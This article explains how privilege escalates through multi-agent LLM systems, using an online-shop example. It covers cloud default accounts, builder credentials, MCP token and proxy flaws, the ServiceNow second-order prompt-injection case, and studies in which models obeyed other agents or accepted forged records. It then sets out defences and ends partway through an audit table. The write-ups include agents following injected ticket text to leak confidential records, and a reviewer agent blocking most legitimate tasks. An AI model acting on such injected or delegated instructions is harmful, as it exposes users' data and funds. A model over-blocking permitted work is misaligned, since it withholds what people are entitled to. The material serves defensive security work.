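Suppose the shop gives the triage agent one tool for sorting tickets and another for looking up customers. The agent runs under the records agent's service account, which can read and edit every customer file. The account can also read the company's cloud storage, where an old script contains a key for the payment service. An attacker who can run code inside the triage agent could use this account to edit customer files and read the key, which might then give them access to the payment service.

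| Step | What the attacker can newly use |
|---|---|
| 0 | The triage agent |
| 1 | The access token of the shared service account |
| 2 | The ticket system, the customer database and the cloud storage |
| 3 | The payment key in the storage |
| 4 | The payment service |

No administrator ever allowed the triage agent to pay refunds, yet it is only four arrows away from the payment service.

An attacker who can only write tickets has less reach than one who holds the agent's access token. Ticket text can influence how the agent uses its tools, but it does not give the attacker the token.

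| What the attacker controls | Ticket system | Customer database | Cloud storage | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a ticket | Sort tickets, through a tool | Look up customers, through a tool | No access | No access |
| Code inside the agent | Everything the account permits | Read and edit every file | Read every file | Pay refunds, with the key from storage |

This difference depends on the tools being narrow. If the shop also gave the agent a general tool for running code, an attacker might need only a ticket to reach everything in the lower row. If the agent instead had its own account for sorting tickets and no look-up tool, neither attacker would get beyond the ticket system.

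Administrators can easily miss some of the arrows in the access graph. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team warned that people who build agents sometimes paste keys into an agent during testing and leave them there, where anyone who can view the agent's definition may be able to read them. The graph should also include the people who can use an agent. In an example from Veza, which sells software for mapping access, the graph connects the people who can query a finance agent, the service account it runs under, and the data that account can read.

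Another arrow might lead from the triage agent to the finance agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) lists instructions from one agent to another as one of five routes to excessive privileges. Permission settings alone do not show whether this arrow exists, because it depends on how the finance agent responds to the triage agent's messages.

### Agents that run under a platform's service account

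A company deploying an agent on a cloud platform has to choose an identity for it, and the quickest choice is the platform's default. On Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for running agents, the default was a service account that Google creates and manages. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, this account receives its role on the whole project, which groups a company's cloud resources. If the shop kept all three agents' files in one project, the role would apply to all of those files.

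Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which the security company Palo Alto Networks published in March 2026, describes a test of what this account could reach. The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool that revealed the account's credentials. Those credentials let them list and read all files in the project's Cloud Storage, whether or not the agent needed them.

The researchers also gained access to parts of Google's own infrastructure. They downloaded restricted software images that form the core of the service and could see that others existed. They found another internal storage area named in deployment files but could not open it. Google confirmed that its controls prevent the account from altering the production images, so an attacker could not have used this access to plant malicious code in them.

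The Unit 42 researchers began with permission to deploy an agent, and someone with that permission may already be able to read the project's files. The default account is more dangerous if an attacker can start with fewer rights. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, had tested this two months earlier in *Double Agent*. They needed only the right to update an existing agent and had no permission to read storage. They added code to one of the agent's tools, and when someone used the tool, the code gave the researchers access to the service account's credentials. With these, an attacker could read all chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the files in Cloud Storage.

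Their other test used Ray on Vertex AI, a service for running large AI workloads on a cluster of machines. A user with a read-only role could open a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine. From there, the user could obtain the credentials of another Google-managed account, then read and change stored files, logs and data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended".

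On Google Cloud, a stolen access token is useful only for actions that both the account's permissions and the access token's scope allow:

Effective access = account permissions ∩ access token scope

In Unit 42's test, the scope extended to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow it, but the account had no permission to use those services by default. In the Ray test, the account had permission to obtain access tokens for other service accounts, but the scope blocked it from doing so. In each case, one setting was too broad and the other prevented further movement. If an administrator later gave the Agent Engine account access to Drive for a new feature, that would remove the only barrier. The defender should therefore draw an arrow in the graph only where both the scope and the permissions allow the action, and update the graph when either changes.

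Both teams demonstrated these routes in tests, and neither reports that an attacker has used them. In the Agent Engine tests, the researchers had to put their own code into an agent. A contractor who maintains the triage agent's tools could do that, as could the developer of a ready-made agent that the shop downloads and deploys, but a customer who can only submit tickets could not.

Google has since changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original test may no longer work, but the default account still exists. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* explains that agents on Agent Runtime, the successor to Agent Engine, can run under this account or one that the company supplies, and can access everything that the account can. A newer option, described in Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, gives each agent its own identity, with access tokens that work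 only in the agent's intended runtime environment.

An attacker may sometimes be able to obtain a platform's credentials without running code. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* describes how researchers in 2024 got past a block on internal web addresses in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. They could request access tokens for the platform's own identity and apparently read and change documents in an internal database. Several customers shared this environment, so the flaw might have exposed one customer's data to another.

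The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious tool server can lead a host to internal systems, including the service that issues cloud credentials, if the host opens web addresses from the server without checking them. The server can do this because it supplies some of the addresses that the host uses to log in.

### Agents that run with their builder's credentials

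Someone who connects a Copilot Studio agent to a business system can choose whether the connection uses the credentials of the person asking the agent or those of the agent's builder, whom Microsoft calls the "maker". Microsoft warns in its documentation that if the connection uses the builder's credentials, users might retrieve information or perform actions that only the builder's account permits.

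Suppose a manager at the online shop builds an agent to answer questions about suppliers and connects it to the finance system with the manager's own credentials. A warehouse worker who cannot log in to that system can now ask the agent for a supplier's bank details. The worker needs no injected text or stolen password, because the agent is doing what the manager built it to do. The worker can still do only what the agent's tool allows, so if the tool can only look up suppliers, the worker cannot use the manager's permission to pay invoices.

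*Inside Copilot Studio*, by the security company BeyondTrust, gives the example of an agent on the messaging service Slack that answers questions about the work-tracking system Jira. If the agent is available to everyone on Slack, guest contractors could use it to read Jira tickets they could not open themselves. BeyondTrust reports that its researchers repeatedly find agents that use their builders' credentials.

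Microsoft's security team describes a support employee who connects a help-desk agent to a customer database and turns off the login requirement because the agent is only for internal use. Microsoft suggests that such agents are common in real companies and that security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one. Microsoft's account is evidence that companies use risky settings, but it does not describe attacks that exploited them.

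BeyondTrust and Microsoft differ on which credentials Copilot Studio selects by default. BeyondTrust writes that it often preselects the builder's. Microsoft's security team writes that the default is the user's, but also that certain tools default to the builder's, which may explain the difference. A separate setting controls which options builders can choose, and it allows both unless an administrator changes it.

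Builders can have good reasons to use their own credentials. Duffy (2026), writing on Microsoft's support forum, wanted colleagues to use an agent to get answers from ServiceNow, an IT support platform. Duffy had read-only access and considered that sufficient for the tool. Selecting builder credentials let them do so. This may be reasonable for an agent that reads general help articles, but it is much riskier if the builder can also see confidential complaints.

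Microsoft planned to make a block on builder credentials generally available on 25 August 2026, according to a notice republished by Itelio, an IT company. The block is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, every tool in the affected agents immediately requires the user's own login. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail because no user is there to log in.

The shop's triage agent starts when a ticket arrives, so it could not work under this rule. It would need its own identity, and the shop would again have to decide what that identity is allowed to access.

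Builder credentials can also remain in use after the agent is no longer needed. Microsoft warns that a published agent can still respond to calls when nobody normally uses it, and that agents may keep running after their owners leave the company. A similar problem can arise if the manager who built the agent takes on new responsibilities and gains access to payroll data in the same finance system. A tool with broad search functions might then make that data available to the agent's users too.

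### Access tokens that the wrong service accepts

A tool server can create an unintended route between systems if it doesn't check an access token's audience, which is the service the token is for.

Suppose the triage agent sends an access token to the parcel tracker with each request, and the customer database trusts the same login service. The database should reject tokens issued for the tracker. If it checks only that a token is genuine and has not expired, whoever controls the tracker can use the agent's token to open the database. The graph then contains an arrow from the tracker to the database, although the company never connected them.

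Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any access token that the login service did not issue for it, and requires a host to name the intended server when it requests a token. Naming the server helps only if the login service supports this feature. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that implementations still widely omit both steps, although the requirement for hosts dates from June 2025.

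A related error, called token passthrough, occurs when a server forwards the access token it received to another service. That service may treat the token as already checked by the first server. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, callers may also be able to bypass the first server's rate limits and request checks by using the token directly with the second service. The logs can show the wrong identity too. To prevent these problems, the specification requires the server to obtain a separate access token for each protected service it calls.

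An access token for the right server can still permit too much. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a host that requests every scope a server offers, including files, databases and administrative functions. If the token leaks through a log, an attacker can use all of those scopes without another approval. Revoking the token would stop the attacker but also interrupt every legitimate task that depends on it.

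Some identifiers can become credentials by mistake. An MCP server may track work in progress with a reference, such as a shopping cart number, that the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument. If the server does not check who owns the cart, anyone who learns the number can change the cart. The agent receives these references in tool results, which become part of its conversation, and could accidentally include one in a summary or a reply to a customer. The server should check the caller's identity each time, even if the reference is hard to guess.

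MCP's security guidance describes these errors as possible ways to attack a system, not as reported incidents. WorkOS's observation suggests the missing checks are a practical problem but does not show how often attackers exploit them.

### Proxies that reuse a person's approval

An MCP proxy server connects several client programs to an outside service, such as accounting software. When an employee first uses the proxy, the accounting service prompts them to approve the proxy's access to their data. If they agree, the service may save the approval in their browser and skip the prompt next time.

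However, the proxy may use the same fixed ID with the accounting service for every client program. If an attacker registers a malicious program with the proxy and persuades the employee to open a link, the accounting service may recognize the proxy's ID and skip the request for approval. The attacker's program can then obtain access in the employee's name. The proxy is a confused deputy because it uses the employee's approval of one program to give access to another.

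According to Model Context Protocol, the attack requires all of these conditions:

- The proxy uses one fixed ID with the outside service.
- New client programs can register themselves with the proxy.
- The outside service remembers the user's consent.
- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each client program.

The proxy's operator can always fix the last condition, and the specification requires this fix. Before contacting the accounting service, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client program's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the credentials. Legitimate users must approve each new program one extra time. An employee who sees many such pages might still approve a malicious program without reading the details.

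WorkOS points out that the July 2026 version of MCP discourages the older method of self-registration. The replacement method also lets a login service accept programs it has not seen before, so a proxy that uses one fixed ID still needs its own consent page.

This attack targets an employee's browser and does not depend on a language model making a mistake. The attacker gains whatever access the employee has through the proxy, which could be more than any agent in the shop has. A security test that only puts malicious text into tickets and tool results would miss this attack.

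## How can a low-privilege user get a privileged agent to act?

A customer of the online shop can write tickets but cannot issue refunds. If text in a ticket leads the triage agent to request a refund, and the finance agent pays it, the customer has reached the payment service through the two agents without stealing a credential. Each agent used only its own permissions.

A low-privilege user can get a privileged agent to act through second-order prompt injection, in which the agent that reads the attacker's text gets another agent to act on it. Reid and colleagues point out that one agent can misuse another's authority this way only if the system lets agents delegate tasks and the receiving agent treats the request as legitimate. ServiceNow and Microsoft have offered business platforms that allow this delegation by default.

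### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow's platform handles IT support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how its researcher Aaron Costello used a support ticket to get information that the ticket's author had no right to see.

Costello set up several agents that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised support tickets, and another could read, create and change records in many tables. Costello also created a user who could submit tickets but could not read other people's.

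That user submitted a ticket with an instruction hidden in its description. When the administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, the agent followed the instruction. It lacked the necessary tools, so the platform found the second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

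In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send the contents of records by email. Three default settings made it possible for the agents to work together:

- The default model supported agent discovery, which lets the platform search for another agent that can do a task.
- The platform automatically put agents in the same team if they served the same chat assistant, and agents in a team could call each other.
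- The platform marked every published agent as discoverable.

An administrator who published two agents to the same assistant would therefore have connected them without meaning to. The attack also required tools that ran without human approval, so AppOmni recommends supervising powerful tools and splitting agents into separate teams.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that this was not a software bug and told The Hacker News that it was "expected behavior" under certain default settings. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, and it does not report how often the attack succeeded. The case shows that the attack was possible, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it against a company.

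### The requester's rights and the author's rights

Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the user who starts the interaction. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the same remedy for a confused deputy, which is to have the agent act with the requesting user's permissions instead of its own wider ones.

In the ServiceNow case, this remedy did not help because the requester was an administrator, who was allowed to read the confidential ticket and edit the other one. The instruction came from the ticket's author, whose rights the platform never checked. The administrator's rights helped the attacker, because if a junior support worker had asked for the summary, the agents could have reached only what that worker could access.

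Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a stricter rule. Let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that person or agent *u* has permission for action *a*, and let *I*(*a*) be everyone whose information influenced the action. The two rules are:

Usual rule: allow *a* if *P*(requester, *a*)

Stricter rule: allow *a* if *P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in *I*(*a*)

Under the stricter rule, the system refuses an action if it does not know who influenced it. In the ServiceNow case, *I*(*a*) would include the administrator and the ticket's author. If the platform treated reading a ticket as an action, it would have refused to open the confidential ticket, because the other ticket's author had no permission to read it.

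Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that a defence cannot guarantee this protection if it relies only on the user's request and what the model receives. Suppose an authorised employee and an attacker write documents with identical text. The model receives the same input in both cases, so a defence with fixed rules must make the same decision, which either allows a forbidden action or blocks a permitted one. A model may still stop most attacks in practice, but a guarantee requires a separate record of who wrote each piece of text.

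That record is hard to keep accurate when agents summarise each other's work, because the database may list only the triage agent as the author of a ticket summary.

The stricter rule can also block useful work. Every refund in the online shop starts with a ticket from a customer who has no right to issue refunds, so the rule would block every refund. The shop would have to give customers a limited right, such as the right to trigger a refund on their own order after a check. *Conflux* describes such grants, but the working system does not support them yet. The order of steps also matters because an agent can safely finish an action before it reads an outsider's text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do not claim that their system keeps agents useful, and their tests with agents covered only tasks that read data.

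### Connected Agents in Copilot Studio

At its Build conference in 2025, Microsoft announced Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that lets agents use one another. For example, a company that has built an agent for sending official emails can let its other agents use it instead of building the same tool again. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* reports that the feature was on by default for every new agent. Other agents in the same environment, a shared workspace for a company's agents and data, could use that agent's knowledge, tools and topics (prepared conversations).

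Zenity Labs demonstrated the risk with a customer support agent that used its builder's credentials to send emails from the company's official address. The researchers connected their own agent to it and sent emails through the support agent that appeared to come from the company. An employee about to leave the company could do the same if they had permission to build agents, and would not need to inject any text.

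The calls left no messages in the support agent's activity log, although they did appear in the log of the attacker's agent, which made them. The support agent's owner might therefore investigate a strange email and find nothing. Copilot Studio also did not show owners which agents had connected to theirs. Underhill (2025), in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, wrote that standard audit mechanisms fail to capture this abuse. This claim goes further than what Zenity Labs found.

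In April 2026, Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* still said that agents in the same environment can connect to each other by default. Owners can prevent this by turning off "Let other agents connect to and use this one". Even with the setting on, a person can connect to an agent only if it is published and they own it or have been given shared access. Zenity Labs advises companies to assume that anyone on the internet can reach an agent with the setting on. This is a cautious assumption, because an outsider would still need a route, such as a public chatbot that an employee had connected to the agent.

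Unless its builder clears a checkbox, such a chatbot sends the connected agent both the task and the conversation history, including anything an outsider wrote in it.

Microsoft uses a different design for declarative agents, which run in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Connect to other agents from a declarative agent*, each agent's definition must list the agents it can call, and users must install those agents before using them. Such a list would limit which agents a legitimate agent could call after a malicious ticket misled it. It would give less protection against an employee who builds the calling agent, because that employee also writes the list.

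### Do models obey other agents more readily?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get agents to install malicious software on a test machine. They tested 18 models available in mid-2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seventeen models complied at least once when the request came from a user, and 15 did when it was in a document. All 18 complied when another agent read the document and passed the request on.

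These counts may overstate how uniformly vulnerable the models are. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The most effective prompt worked on 78% of models when it came from a document and on all of them when it came through another agent.

Only three models resisted the request when it came from a user or a document but obeyed it when it came from another agent. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so its obedience may reflect that job description as much as any special trust in other agents.

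The difference was larger in more recent coding agents. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex carried out none of 13 harmful tasks when the instructions came from a file, but all 13 when a second agent received them labelled as a user's request.

In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the possible causes. They wrote 30 harmful requests and a version of each disguised as routine work. They sent some directly to a model and others through a planner, a second model that turned the request into steps. In one condition, the model's instructions also stated that the planner had validated and approved the task. The table shows how often another model judged that the answer complied, out of 90 answers per cell.

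| Model | Plain request | Disguised request | Disguised, through a planner | Disguised, through a planner, marked as approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 64% | 41% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 26% | 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 23% | 28% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 36% | 50% | 41% | 57% |

The approval raised compliance on Gemini and DeepSeek, barely changed it on GPT and lowered it on Claude. With only 30 scenarios, none of these differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The disguise had a clearer effect. In a larger set of 114 scenarios, it raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points on three of the models and had almost no effect on Claude.

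The planner reduced compliance with harmful requests mainly when it refused. In one analysis, GPT-4o-mini complied in 6% of cases after the planner refused and in 79% after it produced steps. A company therefore cannot rely on a planner to make a harmful request safer by rewriting it.

When Liu and colleagues changed the instructions to tell the model to evaluate the task independently instead of describing it as approved, compliance fell from 60% to 13% on GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23% on DeepSeek. The models had no tools and only wrote text, so the results measure their willingness to help, not completed attacks.

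### Weak readers and forged records

An attacker can also mislead a privileged agent with a false record that contains no instruction. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this in Claude Code and Codex by adding forged records to a folder of records about 180 fictional facts. A careful reader could recognise the forgeries, partly because they lacked a reference line that all the genuine records had.

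Claude Opus 5 accepted the false claim in 1 of 180 cases when it read the folder itself, and in 75 when it delegated the reading to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. With a different forgery, the number of cases in which Codex accepted the claim rose from 0 to 44 when its main model, GPT-5.6-sol, delegated to the weaker GPT-5.6-terra. When the sub-agents were as strong as the main agent, Claude Code accepted the false claim in none of 180 cases and Codex in one.

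Delegation therefore did little harm unless the sub-agent was weaker. Opus 5 noticed that the origin details were missing in all 180 cases when it read the forged records itself, but Haiku reported this in only 96. Opus 5 still accepted the claim in 21 of those 96 cases, so Haiku's omissions explain only part of the problem.

Strong models were not always reliable, even without delegation. A forged correction notice misled Codex, working alone, in 172 of 180 cases. However, explicit instructions hidden in the files failed in every system in which Wang and Mannby tested them.

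Moving the online shop's triage agent to a cheaper model can give it a separate rate limit, but the finance agent may then depend on a weaker model's summaries. A customer might attach a forged note in which the company appears to promise a refund, and the triage agent might report the promise as fact. Wang and Mannby tested answers to questions, not payments, so the size of this risk is unknown.

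The shop could reduce this risk by having the finance agent read the original record. In a smaller test with 40 cases per condition, Claude Code accepted the false claim in 15 cases with ordinary delegation, in one with a warning that the records might be unreliable, and in none when the main agent was instructed to read the record itself. Reading everything twice would cost more, but the shop could limit the second reading to the few documents that support a payment.

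A suspicious agent may instead block legitimate requests. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) put a forged approval into a document and had an agent running Gemma 4 review the proposed action. They ran 36 legitimate and 24 unsafe tasks three times each. The reviewer approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without a separate permission check, but blocked 59% of the legitimate ones. An attacker who failed to get a refund this way could still stop many customers from getting theirs.

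In tests with a permission check, a filter that removed the forged approvals before the review reduced the share of legitimate tasks blocked from 49% to 7%. With the filter, the reviewer approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the permission check stopped them.

### Is this only prompt injection?

A sceptic could argue that the ServiceNow attack was ordinary prompt injection with an extra step. If the first agent had ignored the instruction in the ticket, the second would not have received a request. A single agent with both sets of tools could have followed the same instruction.

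Delegation can increase the damage that injected text does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that defenders should consider both how to block malicious text and what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to use. Once ServiceNow's summarising agent could call the records agent, a malicious ticket could expose or change other records. An administrator who checked only the summarising agent's own tools might expect a misleading summary at worst.

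Delegation can also remove the information an agent needs to recognise an attack. The finance agent might receive a request to refund an order without seeing the suspicious ticket that prompted it. The request would also come from another company agent, which could make it look legitimate.

An attack may still succeed after an agent refuses to carry it out. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes several cases in which a sub-agent refused to act for safety reasons but the wider system still ran the harmful code. In one case, after another agent declined to produce the code, the orchestrator reread the attacker's file and ran the code.

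In the Copilot Studio demonstration, the researchers called the support agent through a permitted connection and needed no prompt injection. A filter that looks for malicious instructions in tickets or documents would therefore not have stopped them.

Delegation can also stop an attack. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their test on three models with a tool meant only for checking network connections. The attack still worked when the request came from a user or a document, but it failed through a second agent, which took only the network address from the message. With a tool that could also start other programs, the attack through the second agent succeeded again.

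## Which permission settings limit the movement, and what do they leave open?

In the ServiceNow test, the administrator already had every right that the attacker needed, so a check of the administrator's rights stopped nothing. A stricter system would also check what the agent is for and what the current task requires. It would allow an action only if it belongs to the user's rights, the agent's scope and the task's grant, which is a list of what this one task may do:

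Allowed actions = user's rights ∩ agent's scope ∩ task's grant

The entries in these sets need to be as specific as "Refund order 1042, up to $38", because "issue refunds" covers every order in the database. The check also has to run outside the model. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, places it between the agent and the tool, so a call reaches the tool only after the system has authorised it.

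### The rule in the online shop

In the shop's loose setup, nobody checked the customer's access rights or limited the task, so an attacker who ran code inside the triage agent could use its shared service account to reach the payment key.

To apply the rule, the shop gives customers the right to refunds on their own orders, up to the price they paid. It limits the finance agent's scope to refunds of up to $200, and the host creates a grant for each ticket. Suppose a customer writes about order 1042, which cost $38.

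| Proposed action | Customer's rights | Agent's scope | Task's grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance agent refunds $38 on order 1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Finance agent refunds $150 on order 1042 | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Finance agent refunds another customer's order | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Finance agent refunds the same customer's order 1043 | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
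| Triage agent refunds $38 on order 1042 | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |

A manager might ask the finance agent to work through the day's refund tickets. If the manager may refund any order and the agent may refund any order up to $200, applying both limits blocks only refunds above $200. If the grant covers "today's refunds", text in one ticket could still lead the agent to refund the wrong order in the queue. A separate grant for each ticket, with the order number and amount fixed, would prevent that. In the ServiceNow test, a grant to read one ticket and write its summary would have blocked the copying of the confidential ticket.

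The grant protects the shop only if the attacker cannot influence it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that uses only the user's objective to determine which tools are necessary. That works when an employee states the objective, but in the shop the objective comes from the ticket, which an attacker can write. Ordinary code should therefore create the grant from the order database, after checking who bought the item, what it cost and whether the shop has already refunded it.

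Someone has to write such a rule for each kind of ticket, and tickets that fit no rule go to staff. The rule also can't detect when a customer falsely claims not to have received the parcel, and all three sets allow the action that customer requests.

### A separate identity for each agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have its own identity and keys. The company should list them in a registry, refuse any agent or key that is missing from it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents running.

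For the shop, this closes the route from the triage agent through the shared account to the payment key.

The shop should also create the account itself, because a platform's default account may have much broader access, as the Vertex AI tests showed. The administrator can start with no permissions and add each one that a normal task needs. This takes time, and rare tasks cause problems later. An agent that passed its tests in March might fail in December on the first return from abroad, because nobody had thought to give it access to the customs database.

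Separate names do not guarantee separate access. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a tool server that runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it directly should take its credentials from its environment rather than through a login service. If all three agents start such servers in an environment that contains the same key, the servers have the same rights, whatever the registry lists.

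A separate identity also does not prevent misuse within an agent's own scope. Text in a ticket can still cause the finance agent to pay a refund it has permission to pay.

### Access tokens for one service and a short time

MCP requires each access token to work for only one server, so the operator of one tool cannot use its token to access another. But authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone who can reach it. Companies therefore have to check whether each server requires authorisation.

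Short lifetimes for access tokens are recommended but not required. In May 2026, the NSA criticised the previous version for not requiring tokens to expire or specifying how to revoke them. At 600 calls a minute, a thief could make 6,000 calls with a token that lasts ten minutes and 864,000 with one that lasts a day.

An expiring access token gives less protection against someone who controls the agent itself, because the host may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens. Long tasks often need refresh tokens because, as Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an agent can keep working across several systems long after the user's last input. The new version of MCP explains how hosts can request refresh tokens for such work.

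Scopes can also grow during a task. If a server refuses a call because the access token's scope is too narrow, the host can ask for a wider one, which MCP calls step-up authorisation. The new request should include everything the host requested before. If *S*(*k*) is the scope after *k* such requests and *C*(*k*) is what the server demanded in the latest one, then:

*S*(*k*) = *S*(*k* − 1) ∪ *C*(*k*)

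Suppose the records agent starts with permission to read customer files, later needs to edit one, and then needs to export a list. Its latest access token permits all three, although it might never need to edit a file again. The specification is designed this way so that agents don't have to keep asking for permissions they already had. The shop can limit this buildup of permissions by discarding the access token after each ticket and starting again with the narrow scope.

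Agents that act without a user may either attempt a step-up, which is a request for wider access, or give up. Giving up is safer for the triage agent because nobody is there to judge whether a ticket justifies that access.

A similar risk arises at the start of a connection. A server should specify which scopes a call needs, but if it doesn't, the host is supposed to request every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only basic scopes, but if the operator has listed every scope, a compliant host will request them all.

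When a tool server needs to call another service, it can use OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 standard, to swap its access token for a new one instead of passing the original along. The new token can be restricted to that service and can name both the customer and the agent acting for them. However, under the standard, the login service decides the new token's scope, so the shop must configure that service never to grant a wider scope than the original token had.

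### Grants that can only shrink

Letting agents delegate only what they can do themselves would block every refund in the shop, because the triage agent has no permission to issue refunds and so could never ask the finance agent to issue one.

The shop can solve this by keeping an agent's scope separate from the task's grant. The host creates the grant and each agent passes on all or part of it, so for every step *k* in the chain:

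grant(*k* + 1) ⊆ grant(*k*)

An agent can carry a permission that its own scope does not let it use:

| Agent | Grant it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Sort ticket 8813, read order 1042, refund order 1042 up to $38 | Sort the ticket |
| Records agent | Read order 1042 | Read the order |
| Finance agent | Refund order 1042 up to $38 | Pay the refund |

If the ticket contains an instruction to refund order 2077, the triage agent can repeat it to the finance agent, but it can't add order 2077 to the grant. The host should keep the grant and give the agents only a reference to it, since an agent that could edit its grant could widen it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise advise that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that delegations should expire and leave a record of who granted what.

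Many business systems can't enforce limits this specific. If the payment service supports only a general permission to issue refunds, the shop has to add its own check in front of the service and make sure no agent can bypass that check. Legitimate work can also require more access than the original grant allows. If the records agent finds that the parcel belonged to a different order, it has to request a new grant from the host, which delays the response to the customer.

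### Fewer links between agents

A company with *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way links between them, which is 6 for three agents and 380 for twenty. Most of these links serve no purpose. The shop needs only the links from the triage agent to the other two, and with discovery off by default, an administrator would have to create both.

AppOmni recommends putting agents on ServiceNow's platform in separate teams, which would stop an agent that summarises tickets from recruiting one that edits records. The agencies' guidance similarly suggests dividing agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads outside material does not also act on it.

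Separating agents into teams leaves open the links they need for their work. The triage agent must reach the finance agent, and an attacker can use the same route. Agents with no link between them can still influence each other when one reads customer files that another writes. AppOmni accepts that an attack may still succeed within a team, but separation limits the damage to what that team can do.

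### What a person can usefully approve

AppOmni advises that tools that change records or send emails should run in supervised mode, where a user confirms each action. Supervised mode would have given the administrator in the ServiceNow test a chance to notice that a request for a summary had turned into an edit. However, if one platform setting is on, an agent with even one unsupervised tool runs all its tools without supervision. The setting is off by default, but an administrator should confirm that nobody has changed it.

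Under the agencies' guidance, designers and operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could try to persuade it that a payment is routine.

Approval takes staff time. If the shop pays 200 refunds a day and each check takes 30 seconds, an employee spends 100 minutes a day on checks. If one request a month is fraudulent, that employee approves about 6,000 refunds for each one that should be refused, and will probably stop reading closely. Requiring approval only for refunds above $50 might reduce the number of checks to 20 a day, or ten minutes of work. An attacker could then stay below $50, so the shop would also need a daily limit on the total agents can refund without approval.

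A flood of requests can also exhaust the approver. A thousand false claims would add more than eight hours of checking, and genuine customers would wait behind them. The host could cap open requests per customer, but that does little against someone with many accounts.

If the approval screen shows the finance agent's explanation, the employee may be reading text that the attacker influenced. The host should instead take the order, price, recipient and ticket author directly from the company's records. The approval should cover only that payment and expire if any detail changes.

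For decisions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest that several agents give approval instead of a person. This saves staff time, but the agents could all make the same mistake if they rely on the same forged note or misleading summary.

Approval of a tool can also become outdated. The NSA warns that the operator of an MCP server can often change what the server does, or what data it uses, without a new approval. In one demonstration the NSA cites, a malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, replaced it after the second use, and then got the host to reveal a user's WhatsApp messages. A host could store a fingerprint of each tool's description and suspend the tool if the description changes, but legitimate updates would then interrupt work until someone reviewed them. The fingerprint would also miss a server that changed its behaviour but kept its description.

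### Blocking builder credentials

Microsoft's block on builder credentials in Copilot Studio was delayed. Notices republished by Itelio first gave a release date of 19 September 2025, then 30 October. On 2 July 2026, Microsoft's roadmap (Microsoft, 2026) still listed the feature as in development, with a preview dated September 2025 and general release due in August. Microsoft now documents how to turn it on. Administrators relying on it should confirm that the option appears in their company's settings and is selected.

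The block stops a warehouse worker from using a manager's access to the finance system through an agent. It also stops tools from using stored API keys. Agents can still be misused by, or through, users who have wide rights themselves.

Because the block stops agents that run in the background, the shop should not apply it everywhere. Microsoft applies it to an environment or a group of environments, so the shop could put the agents that employees talk to in an environment with the block. The triage agent, with its own account, could go in an environment without it.

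Another planned control, which Microsoft (2026) listed as in development in July, would stop people from sharing agents that depend on unsafe identities such as a builder's credentials. Builders could still use their own credentials while testing an agent alone, when the practice does the least harm.

### An audit with ten questions

In February 2026, Microsoft's security team published a list of ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio agents, with ready-made searches to find them. The questions below apply the list to the shop.

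| Misconfiguration | Question for the shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with the whole organisation | Can warehouse staff open the finance agent? | Share only with groups that need it |
| No login | Can anyone with the link use the records agent? | Require a login across the environment |
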